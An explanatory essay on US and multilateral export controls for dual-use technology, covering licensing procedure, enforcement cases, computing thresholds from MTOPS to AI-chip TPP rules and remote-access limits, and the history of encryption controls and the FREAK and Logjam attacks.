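# What Export Controls Teach about Governing Dual-Use AI, and Industry's Part in It

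## How export controls on dual-use technology work

Export controls are laws that require companies to get their government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. They cover weapons and also dual-use items, which are harder to regulate because they have civilian uses as well as military or otherwise dangerous ones. For example, the image intensifier in a soldier's night-vision goggles also lets a film crew film wild elephants after dark. Governments don't want to ban trade in dual-use items or ignore it, so most industrial countries require a licence for sales that look risky and allow the rest.

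Definitions of "dual-use" vary. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*, a think-tank brief on AI, uses the civilian-and-military definition and contrasts it with an American policy on pathogen research that also covers risks to public health, crops and the environment. Analysts disagree about how well either definition fits an AI model.

The American system is the best one to learn first because its rules also apply abroad. A machine built in another country can fall under US rules if it contains enough controlled American parts or was made using American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whose legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). BIS describes its remit as commercial items, and some military ones, with actual or possible "military, terrorist,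 or proliferation applications". Proliferation here means the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The State Department controls exports of most arms under separate rules.

Under the EAR, a sale can need a licence because of the item, the end use or the end user. A published control list describes items by technical parameters, and whether a listed item needs a licence depends on its destination. A sale can also need a licence if the buyer intends a use the rules single out, such as work on a missile or a nerve agent, or if the buyer is a person or organisation of concern, whatever it plans to do with the purchase. A licence requirement that applies to an unlisted item because of its use or user is called a catch-all control. According to BIS, most US commercial exports need no licence.

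### One sale, start to finish

Suppose a firm in Colorado makes gravity meters, which measure tiny differences in the Earth's pull. Geologists use them to find ore, and navies can use the same kind of measurement to navigate submarines. A mining company abroad orders one. BIS's *Part 732*, the part of the regulations that guides exporters, lists 29 steps for a sale like this, and BIS also publishes a seven-step version. Five facts determine most of the firm's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

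The firm starts by classifying the instrument, which it does itself. The American control list, called the Commerce Control List, has ten categories, including electronics, computers, and sensors and lasers. Each category has separate groups for equipment, production gear, materials, software and technology. An item that meets an entry's parameters takes that entry's code. For example, sufficiently accurate gravity meters are 6A007, where 6 stands for sensors and lasers and A for equipment. If the firm is unsure, it can ask BIS, which has 14 days to answer. If it doesn't ask and gets the code wrong, it is responsible for the mistake, and the export still required a licence.

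Each code has one or more reasons for control, which for 6A007 are national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. The firm then checks the Country Chart, a grid with countries down the side and reasons along the top, for an X where the buyer's country meets any of these three reasons. If there is one, the firm needs a licence unless a licence exception applies, such as those for temporary exports and replacement parts.

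The firm also checks the mining company against the government's published lists of restricted parties, and looks for "red flags", signs that the instrument may be headed somewhere else. BIS's examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer who declines routine installation and training, a freight forwarder named as the final destination, and equipment ordered for 120 volts in a country that uses 220. Under these know-your-customer rules, the firm may take the customer's word if nothing looks odd. If something does, it has to inquire, and if the answers don't satisfy it, it should drop the sale or report the facts to BIS. It may not "self-blind", for instance by telling its sales staff to steer customers away from discussing end use, and it can be treated as knowing what one of its employees knows.

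Even if the firm finds no problem with the mining company, it still has to apply for a licence. Under BIS's *Part 750*, the agency has nine days to approve the application, announce that it intends to refuse, send it back, or refer it to other departments. Defense, State and Energy can all review it, and each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must cite the statute and regulation that support its view, and one that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection.

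The Pentagon and the Commerce Department have different priorities, so departments disagree over some applications, and the rules provide an appeals process. The chair of an Operating Committee decides first. A department that disagrees can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, but a Senate-confirmed official must sign the appeal. The head of the department must make the next appeal, to a review board under the Commerce Secretary, and the final appeal is to the President. Requiring a more senior official at each step presumably keeps most disputes at the lower levels. The process must end or reach the President within 90 days, not counting time BIS spends waiting for the applicant, checking on the buyer or seeking assurances from a foreign government.

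In practice, the process is faster than that on average. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 gives about 30,500 applications processed in calendar 2025, with an average of 62 days each. That average covers everything from lab equipment to advanced chips, so the Colorado firm can't infer much from it about its own wait.

If BIS intends to deny a licence, it must write to the firm with its reasons and any changes that would lead it to reconsider. The firm has 20 days to respond and can appeal once the denial is final. If BIS approves the licence, it covers only the item, use and parties in the application. Licences often carry conditions, which the firm must pass on to the buyer. The firm files an electronic declaration with its shipment, prints a destination control statement on the invoice, and keeps its records for five years.

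BIS can check what happened after an export, but it does few checks beforehand. In fiscal 2025 its staff completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, only 54 of them before shipment. That is fewer than two for every thousand of the 30,500 applications, though the two counts cover slightly different twelve-month periods. Under the regulations, BIS grants licences "in reliance on representations the applicant made", and a false representation voids the licence from the day of issue.

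So export controls rely a good deal on deterrence. BIS's *Penalties* lists maximum criminal penalties of 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation. The maximum civil penalty, at the 2025 rate, is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which would be worse for many firms because nobody else may then take part in an export with them. Civil and criminal penalties totaled about $324 million in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. BIS presents the increase as a return to strict enforcement, but part of it came from one settlement with the chip-design software company Cadence, which accounted for $95 million of 2025's $108 million in civil penalties.

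### Brushes

The gravity meter was on the list. Coastal PVA Technology's brushes were not, and the company got into trouble anyway.

Coastal, of Rocklin, California, makes brushes out of polyvinyl alcohol, a soft plastic, for cleaning silicon wafers after etching. No entry on the Commerce Control List describes them, so they fall into EAR99, the code for items that are subject to the regulations but not listed. Exporters of EAR99 items don't need to check the Country Chart, and a firm that stopped reading there would conclude that it could ship.

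Coastal needed a licence because of who its customers were. According to BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2026), it sold to two Beijing subsidiaries of SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker, that had been on the Entity List since December 2020. That list names organisations whose activities the US government considers contrary to its security or foreign policy interests, and selling these two any item subject to the EAR, including brushes, required a licence. Between May 2021 and May 2024 Coastal made 18 unlicensed sales to them, worth about $400,088, through two Chinese distributors, sometimes shipping directly to SMIC. Coastal knew where the brushes were going, but a senior executive told BIS that the company hadn't known the rules prohibited unlicensed sales of EAR99 items to these buyers. It had no formal export compliance procedures that might have caught the error. It stopped selling to both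 buyers once it learned of the rule.

At the per-violation rate, Coastal could have owed about $6.7 million. It settled in April 2026 for $1.7 million, more than four times what it had earned from the sales. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) notes that BIS suspended the penalty. The outcome was fairly lenient, and probably sensible for a small firm that had not tried to hide anything.

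Catch-all controls are easiest to obey when they apply to names on a public list. Others depend on how the item will be used. The use-based rules in Part 744 of the EAR cover nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons work, military end uses in a set of named countries, and the making of certain supercomputers and semiconductors. No list of names settles these cases, so the exporter has to rely on what it knows about the customer and on red flags.

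BIS can also act on one company at a time. Under the military end-use rule, it may notify a single exporter that its sale of "any item" now needs a licence because the risk of military use or diversion is too high. This notice, called an is-informed letter, takes effect immediately, and goods already in transit must stop until the company has a licence. The letter lets BIS act quickly, without first drafting a public rule, but it burdens the recipient, who may have planned on the old rule the day before.

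### Where the lists come from

If only one country restricts a product, a buyer it turns down can try a supplier in another country. Western states recognized this early and in 1949 set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic goods from the Soviet Union and its allies. CoCom had no treaty and decided by unanimous consent, so a single member could block another's sale. It kept one list for nuclear items, one for munitions, and an industrial list for dual-use goods such as computers and semiconductors.

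Companies also evaded CoCom's controls. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with eight computer-guided milling machines for ships' propellers, and the United States believed these machines made Soviet submarines much harder to detect. CoCom had a staff of 14 in the 1980s and no power to punish anyone, so national governments responded instead.

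CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Cold War ended, and the Wassenaar Arrangement followed in July 1996. Its 42 members, including Russia, agree common control lists for conventional arms and dual-use items and exchange information about transfers. They decide by consensus, which has since become a problem, and their decisions are not binding. No member can veto another's exports. Before adding a dual-use item, members are supposed to consider whether buyers can get it from non-members, whether its export can be controlled effectively, whether it can be specified clearly and objectively, and whether another regime already covers it. A milling machine meets these criteria more easily than anything that can be sent as a file.

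Three other regimes work in much the same informal way. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear material, equipment and related technology. The Australia Group covers chemicals, biological agents and equipment that could be used for chemical or biological weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers rockets and other unmanned aircraft that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Thirty countries belong to all four.

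None of these groups can fine a company or stop a shipment. Their members enforce the controls under national law, after copying the agreed entries into their own lists. For example, Wassenaar's entry for information-security equipment appears as 5A002 in both the American and European Union lists. The legal basis for the American list is ECRA, and for the EU list it is Regulation 2021/821. A government can also add entries that its partners have not accepted, as the United States has done with AI chips.

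### Exports that nobody ships

Much of what these lists cover is intangible, such as software and technical drawings. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* counts any shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner" as an export. An engineer who emails controlled drawings to a colleague in Seoul has exported them, and so has a company that lets a foreign customer download controlled software. Exports like these are called intangible transfers.

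The same definition also covers some transfers within the country. If a company in Texas shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national who works in its Texas office, the law treats that as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export, and it may need a licence just as a shipment would. An engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, which machines run.

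SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guidance page from the American physics laboratory, lists even a conversation as a release of technology, along with reading plans or specifications and hands-on training with controlled equipment. BIS's *Deemed Exports* excludes American citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals" (certain refugees, for example) from the rule, and lists universities, high-technology laboratories, biochemical firms and computer companies as typical applicants for these licences.

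Without exemptions, a rule this broad would cover ordinary science, but it has two large ones. The first is for published material. BIS exempts unclassified technology and software once they are available to the public, for example through an open subscription or a library, with no restriction on passing them on. Wassenaar and the EU have a comparable exemption for software that is generally available to the public.

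The second exemption covers fundamental research. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and share, and on which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or security reasons. The results are exempt as long as the researchers intend to publish them. The exemption still holds if a sponsor briefly delays a paper to protect a patent. But if a company or laboratory decides to keep a result to itself, the regulations apply to that result.

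Oddly, inventors may need a licence to send an algorithm privately to one customer but not to post it for everyone. The exemption for published work exists partly because nobody can recall a published result, and a free society has other reasons to leave publication alone. Still, the exemption depends on how widely something has spread and takes little account of how dangerous it is.

Both exemptions have limits. Some encryption software stays under the EAR even after publication, and so do certain files for making firearms. Americans also may not support weapons-of-mass-destruction programmes, even with public information.

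### Who does the work

States negotiate the control list entries in Vienna and elsewhere, write them into law, decide on licence applications and punish violations. Exporters do nearly everything else. They classify their goods, check the country chart, screen buyers, look for orders that don't fit the buyer's business and decide whether to apply for a licence. If they decide that they don't need one, they certify this on the export filing, and usually no official reviews the decision before the goods leave. BIS describes industry in its guidance as a "front line of defense".

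In fiscal 2025, BIS's exporter services office answered 35,516 phone calls and emails. These were mostly about how a rule applies to a particular case, not what the rule should be or whether its parameters still describe anything dangerous.

That difference matters for technology that changes quickly. In a state-only approach, governments use their own knowledge to decide what to control and at what threshold. They may ask for comments once before a rule takes effect, and after that companies are expected to comply. Under continuous interaction, government, companies and others with a stake in the outcome repeatedly exchange information, tests and fixes, both before and after a rule or product release, and expect the rule or product to change as a result. Export control today is a hybrid, since states write the rules but depend on firms for almost everything else.

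The Centre for Future Generations wants a "continuous dialogue", mainly among governments, on the dual-use side of advanced AI. Its reason, which applies at least as strongly to companies, is that dual-use frameworks work by identifying particular dangerous uses, and even the tests for what a general-purpose AI system can do are incomplete. By contrast, both the Colorado firm and an official at BIS can read the accuracy of the firm's gravity meter off a specification sheet.

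## Technical thresholds: from 1990s computers to AI chips

Governments can control a gravity meter by its accuracy. Computers are harder to control by their specifications, because the same machine can simulate the weather or a warhead. In the 1990s, American officials worried that China, Russia and other countries would use fast computers to design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft, so they required a licence to export computers above a certain speed.

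To turn a concern like this into a technical threshold, a regulator needs a measure that rises with the danger and that an exporter can calculate before a sale. The regulator can base the threshold on the speed at which a weapons designer could do something new, or on the speed of computers anyone can already buy, since licensing those accomplishes little. The United States relied mostly on the second approach, so its threshold kept changing as the market did.

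### A thousandfold in eight years

In the 1990s, U.S. export controls set computer thresholds in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). According to *Export Controls*, a 1998 report from Congress's audit agency (now the Government Accountability Office), a higher figure means more raw speed in principle, but not necessarily better performance on a given task.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that presidents revised the limit seven times between 1993 and January 2002, mostly in the last two years, and raised it nearly a thousandfold. Limits varied by country, and China was in the third of four tiers, along with Russia, India, Israel and some 45 others. From January 1996, civilian buyers in these countries could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while military buyers needed a licence from 2,000. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the Clinton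 administration replaced both limits with a single one of 28,000 in August 2000. The limit reached 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002, which was 27 times the 1996 limit for civilian buyers in China and 95 times the limit for military ones.

Presidents justified the increases by citing the speed of technical change. The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) gives the same reason and shows how slowly the rules could change. A waiting period required by Congress delayed part of the August 2000 change until the next fiscal year, and two more increases had superseded it by January 2002.

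Congress also required the President to justify each increase by reporting whether other countries sold computers of the newly freed speeds, what military uses such computers had, and how those uses would affect American security. GAO found the case for 190,000 MTOPS weak on all three points. Defense officials told the auditors that the administration had based the level on the market and on what it thought it could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Pentagon's own computing needs, and a 2001 study for the Energy Department had concluded that an effective 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to Chinese nuclear weapons designers.

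The market evidence was also poor. Industry representatives had told Defense officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which come close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available in early 2002, and that foreign competitors would win the business if the limit was not raised. GAO contacted the ten manufacturers named in the President's report and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server by May 2002. Others planned theirs for 2003 or later, or had no plans, because there was little software for such computers and little demand.

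Commerce could have checked the forecast with a formal study of foreign suppliers. Its officials said they hadn't because industry had made its case informally and the department lacked the resources. Commerce defended the decision, saying it had consulted its industry advisory panel regularly and analysed the world market, but it did not give GAO the analysis when asked.

The State Department had a better argument for raising the limit, which was that buyers could get around it by linking small computers into a cluster. In 1999 a Commerce advisory committee reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit the White House set a year later. An Indian research centre had one. GAO concluded in 2000 that controls on individual machines were ineffective, and government and industry experts told it that MTOPS was an outdated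 and invalid measure. But officials at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, said clusters were harder to run than to build, and a 2001 Pentagon analysis found that clusters did not match a single large computer. The limit probably still delayed some buyers, though it no longer matched the computing power they could get.

### Chips built to fit the rule

On 7 October 2022 BIS put new restrictions on chip exports to China. It worried that Chinese developers would use advanced chips to train AI models that would help China design weapons, speed up military decisions and extend surveillance. The rule covered a chip if it exceeded two thresholds, one for computing speed and one, set at 600 gigabytes per second, for how fast it could exchange data with other chips.

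Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, had two products over both limits, the A100 and the newer H100. It made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with the same computing speed but slower connections. Both exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100 and 900 for the H100. Nvidia could sell them to China without a licence.

Slower connections matter because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, but skilled engineers can work around much of the handicap. After a year, BIS had learned that chips outside its rule offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Nvidia had broken no rule. Engineers can design chips to fall just short of a published limit, and a company with billions of dollars of sales at stake has a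 strong reason to do so.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed from its main limits for AI chips and adopted two new measures. The first is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically perform each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and running a neural network consists mostly of repeating this. The formula includes a 2 because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition separately on their data sheets. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length corrects for this, so 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion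 at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800.

The rule's details make the figure harder to manipulate. Exporters must use the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Speeds for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, don't count.

Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100 with sparsity. Without sparsity, the speed is about 989 trillion. That figure already counts multiplications and additions separately, so it equals 2 × MacTOPS, and the TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

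The second measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and the applicable area counts only logic dies made with non-planar transistors. The H100's die is 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. BIS's two lists combine the measures as follows.

| List entry | TPP | Performance density |
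|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, the most powerful chips | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, less powerful chips | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

BIS added a density threshold because a buyer who can't have one large chip might buy many small ones. If Nvidia cut the H100 into nine equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 1,760, far below 4,800. But each would also have a ninth of the area, so the density would still be 19 and all nine would need a licence. If Nvidia cut it into ten, each chip's TPP would fall just under 1,600 and the rule would no longer apply. The buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips, which is roughly the problem that cluster builders had in the 1990s.

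Because video-game chips also do fast arithmetic, BIS excluded from the controls chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP is under 4,800. Non-data-centre chips at or above that threshold can go to China if the exporter notifies BIS first and BIS raises no objection within 25 days.

Nvidia also designed a chip to fit the new limits. The H20, its next chip for China, had a TPP of about 2,370 on a die as large as the H100's. Its performance density was therefore about 2.9, and it fell just outside every row of the table. The US government later bargained over sales of such chips, and in January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain semiconductors for China to case-by-case review.

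### Twelve million TPP

A Chinese company that can't buy an H100 can still rent one. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips after BIS tightened its controls on China, and that data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. In October 2023, BIS mentioned Chinese companies using data centres abroad and asked cloud providers what further rules might help, but it took three years to produce one.

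BIS filed that rule on 16 November 2026 and made the unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale takes the statement as a sign that the agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all.

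The main provision of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

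"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar TechCrunch estimate of about 750. This limit will also become outdated, since a data centre with chips twice as fast would reach it with about 380. WilmerHale points out that it is also low by recent standards, since the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence as a low-volume order.

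Suppose a data centre in Osaka has 2,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to a company in Beijing. The rented chips total 7.9 million TPP, so the new provision does not require a licence. If the company then rents another 300, the total rises to 12.6 million and the data centre needs a licence, although no chip has moved. BIS treats the change of use itself as a transfer, and the operator is responsible even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

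The operator can't avoid the limit by putting 400 of the chips in Tokyo, because BIS adds up computing power across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites that share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Using a middleman doesn't avoid the limit either. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that renting to a company outside the embargoed countries also counts if the exporter has reason to know that the company is training AI models for another company inside one.

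The only exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank products and posts. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. The computing power must be used exclusively for recommendation, and the exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS.

Because all this depends on knowing who the customers are, the rule extends exporters' existing know-your-customer checks. A chip supplier must find out how the foreign data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls them, and keep records of the answers. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. National Law Review (2026) describes this slightly more mildly, as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping.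 The supplier must also tell the recipient that a later change of use will need BIS's permission.

A separate provision now requires a licence to export the chips, whatever their use, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies, but BIS's summary lists only the five. In those five countries, recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier files a monthly report with BIS naming the parties and their parents, the product, its TPP and the quantity. Commerce can add to the list, and has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions.

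The rule also tightens the checks at chip factories. Factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS removed some of the ways to show this for chips whose designers are in listed countries. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS has not already approved.

Companies had little time to prepare because the rule took effect on 19 November, three days after filing. Qualifying shipments already on their way had 30 days' grace. Data centres that already serve the restricted customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is taking comments on the rule, including the 12,000,000 figure, until 19 January, two months after it took effect.

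Some companies' past deals may also have broken the rules. BIS now says its October 2023 rule already covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, including when that company was the main remote user of a data centre, and it advises violators to report themselves. As recently as May, BIS (2026) had told bona fide data-centre operators that they need not stop using their chips "until further notice".

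Lawyers also dispute whether BIS has the power to regulate remote access at all, because BIS earlier advised that selling computing capacity is not an export and supported a bill, not yet law, to give it that authority. BIS now calls the rule a "logical extension" of existing controls.

### Speed as a proxy for harm

A more basic criticism of both MTOPS and TPP is that they measure only a computer's speed, while regulators worry about what people do with it. The same 750 chips can rank advertisements or train a model that finds flaws in military software. Their TPP is identical in both cases, so BIS had to write a separate, purpose-based exemption for recommender systems.

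It's also unclear how fast a computer must be to pose a given danger. Defense officials told GAO that they kept no inventory of national security uses of computers and that compiling one might be impossible. Stanford researchers studying the question for the government concluded in 1998 that nobody had enough information to assess which countries could use fast computers productively for particular military purposes. One commenter on the 2022 chip rule told BIS that China's weapons rely mostly on older chips made in China. BIS agreed that certain weapons might not need the newest chips, but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design advanced weapons do.

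TPP also leaves out things that matter for AI, such as memory speed, which helps when running a finished model. The H20 had faster memory than the H100, but this had no effect on its TPP. Developers also keep getting more out of the same hardware. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours. A company with about 750 such chips, just under the new limit, could repeat that run in roughly five months. V3, released in December 2024, is far behind today's best models, but it would have counted as a frontier model not long before its release.

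The usual reply is that computing power can at least be measured, and that large amounts of it are hard to hide. The first claim is strong because an exporter can work out a chip's TPP from a brochure in a minute, before the sale, and a BIS official will get the same answer. A chip also has to be manufactured by one of a few companies and then shipped.

A training cluster of 100,000 chips needs its own buildings and a great deal of electricity. But 750 H100s fit into 94 standard servers, which one modest hall can hold, and renting them out creates no customs record. At that scale, BIS mostly has to rely on the data centre's knowledge of its customers. Host governments may help. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use.

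Computing power is probably still the best proxy available, since a buyer's intentions are even harder to check and a chip seller can't know a model's abilities in advance. But its link to harm keeps changing, so it needs regular correction, and private companies hold much of the information required for that.

### What the suppliers know

Chipmakers know their products in more detail than BIS does. The 2022 rule measured speed in trillions of "operations" without defining an operation, and commenters pointed out that the industry had no consistent definition either, so two exporters could have reached different answers about the same chip. BIS agreed, and wrote the TPP formula with an advisory committee that includes industry engineers. Another commenter noticed that BIS had unintentionally placed certain computer technology under a licence requirement for every country except Canada, and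 BIS removed the requirement. These corrections suggest that one general complaint was fair, namely that there is a good deal about supply chains and technology that the government does not fully understand.

Suppliers also know what they will sell next year, which a regulator needs to know to set a limit that lasts. But their information is least reliable on this point, because they profit from a higher limit. The Itanium forecast was wrong in the direction that suited the computer industry. Commerce may not have needed a large staff to catch the error, since GAO caught it largely by contacting ten companies.

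Data-centre operators know who rents their chips, how their sites connect and what share of capacity each customer uses. Specification sheets don't include this information, and BIS can't apply the 12,000,000 limit without it.

After October 2022, industry asked BIS to consult it before making rules. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. This objection is serious and applies to most controls on goods that buyers can stockpile. BIS compromised by consulting its advisory committees in advance, issuing the rule at once, and revising it a year later in light of 43 public comments. That worked reasonably well. Rented computing power is different because buyers cannot stockpile future access to a data centre, although a supplier could still rush chips abroad before a rule took effect.

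The November 2026 rule requires suppliers to report to BIS every month. The first reports were due at the start of December, so BIS should have two rounds before the comment period closes. But the reports cover only shipments to American-owned buyers in the five newly licensed countries, who are probably the buyers BIS worries about least.

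## Two software controls that industry fought: encryption and intrusion software

Chipmakers mostly redesigned their products to fit export rules. Software companies have twice organised to change the rules instead, first over limits on encryption in the 1990s and then, from 2015, over a control on tools for breaking into computers. Both times they got most of what they wanted. The two cases only partly support the usual conclusion that governments should have consulted industry earlier, and the years of argument over the second control may have harmed people it was supposed to protect.

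### Encryption

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1954, when armies and governments were almost the only customers, the United States put it on its list of munitions, and the State Department licensed exports. Banks later needed it to protect money transfers, and computer makers such as IBM applied for a licence for each case. Case-by-case licensing worked badly once ordinary people owned computers. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages, and copies spread over the internet.

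The government responded by setting a threshold for key length. A key is a string of bits (zeros and ones), and an attacker with no better method has to try every possible key, so each extra bit doubles the work. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, made a deal with a trade group, the Software Publishers Association. Companies could export software that used either of two ciphers with 40-bit keys after a review of 7 or 15 days. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a fast computer to try them all.

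Key length resembles TPP in that an exporter and an official will always get the same figure. Unlike a TPP limit, a limit on key length worked by making the product less secure for its honest users, because a well-equipped thief can also read any message that the NSA can read.

Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the time, produced two versions of it. The US edition used 128-bit keys for the data and typically 1,024-bit keys for RSA, which the browser and server used to agree on a secret. RSA keys are longer because an attacker breaks them by factoring a large number, which is much quicker than trying every key. The International Edition had 40-bit and 512-bit keys. Netscape built it to fit under an export limit, as Nvidia later did with the H800. The company had to make the strong version inconvenient to download, and most users ended up with the weak one, even in the United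 States.

Software companies argued that foreign buyers could already get strong encryption elsewhere, and that publicity about weak keys was reducing their sales and holding back online shopping. Cryptographers showed how weak the permitted keys were. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit one.

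As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. He sued on constitutional grounds in 1995 with the EFF's help. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and in May 1999 a panel of appeals judges agreed that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained it in advance. The court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. Bernstein got most of what he wanted in practice, but his case left no binding appeals ruling that software is speech.

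The government relaxed its encryption controls in stages. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to add "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain the keys, by the end of 1998. In 1999 the department dropped that condition for 56-bit products and allowed 1,024-bit RSA. In 2000 it let companies export retail encryption of any key length after a review, and it exempted publicly available source code.

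Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, write that Wassenaar members added strong encryption to their common control list in 1998 but left out encryption with shorter keys at the request of the United States and its industry. In 2000 the European Union ended controls on encryption exports between its members, and the Clinton administration soon freed encryption exports to the same countries and a few others.

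Some scholars treat Bernstein's lawsuit as the turning point. Ruohonen and Kimppa also cite Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau, who put more weight on the end of the Cold War, the growth of the computer industry and globalisation. The lawsuit probably made the government act sooner, since officials changed the rules while it was pending. But the broader account better explains why European governments, which were not bound by the First Amendment, moved in the same direction. On that account, industry won largely because the control was already failing, and even a better-organised campaign might well have lost in 1991.

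### The code that stayed

The export rules of the 1990s continued to affect software after their repeal. The designers of TLS (formerly SSL), the protocol that secures "https" web connections, had included weak "export-grade" modes so that products could comply with American law. By 2015 these modes seemed harmless, because modern browsers never requested them and, as the cryptographer Matthew Green recounts in *Attack of the week* (2015), experts believed that almost no servers still offered them.

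In March 2015 researchers from INRIA in France, Microsoft Research and IMDEA in Spain published an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a server, for instance on a shared Wi-Fi network, asks the server for an export-grade RSA key. Several browsers had a bug that made them accept this weak key even though they had asked for a strong one. The attacker then factors the 512-bit key in a few hours and can use the result until the server makes a new key, which often happens only when it restarts. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers cracked an export-grade key from the NSA's own website for about $100. *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, a set of slides by the cryptographer Nadia Heninger, reports that 10 percent of popular sites were vulnerable to FREAK.

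The Logjam attack followed two months later and did not depend on a browser bug. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan et al., 2015) describes this attack on Diffie–Hellman key exchange, another way for two computers to agree on a secret. Both computers do arithmetic with a large prime number that anyone can see, and the export rules had limited that prime to 512 bits. When the browser sends the server a list of the methods it supports, the attacker replaces the list with a request for the export-grade method. The server replies with a 512-bit prime and signs it, but the signature doesn't cover the name of the method. The attacker can therefore change the name back, and the browser accepts the short prime as the server's ordinary choice. The attacker must then work out the secret before the connection times out.

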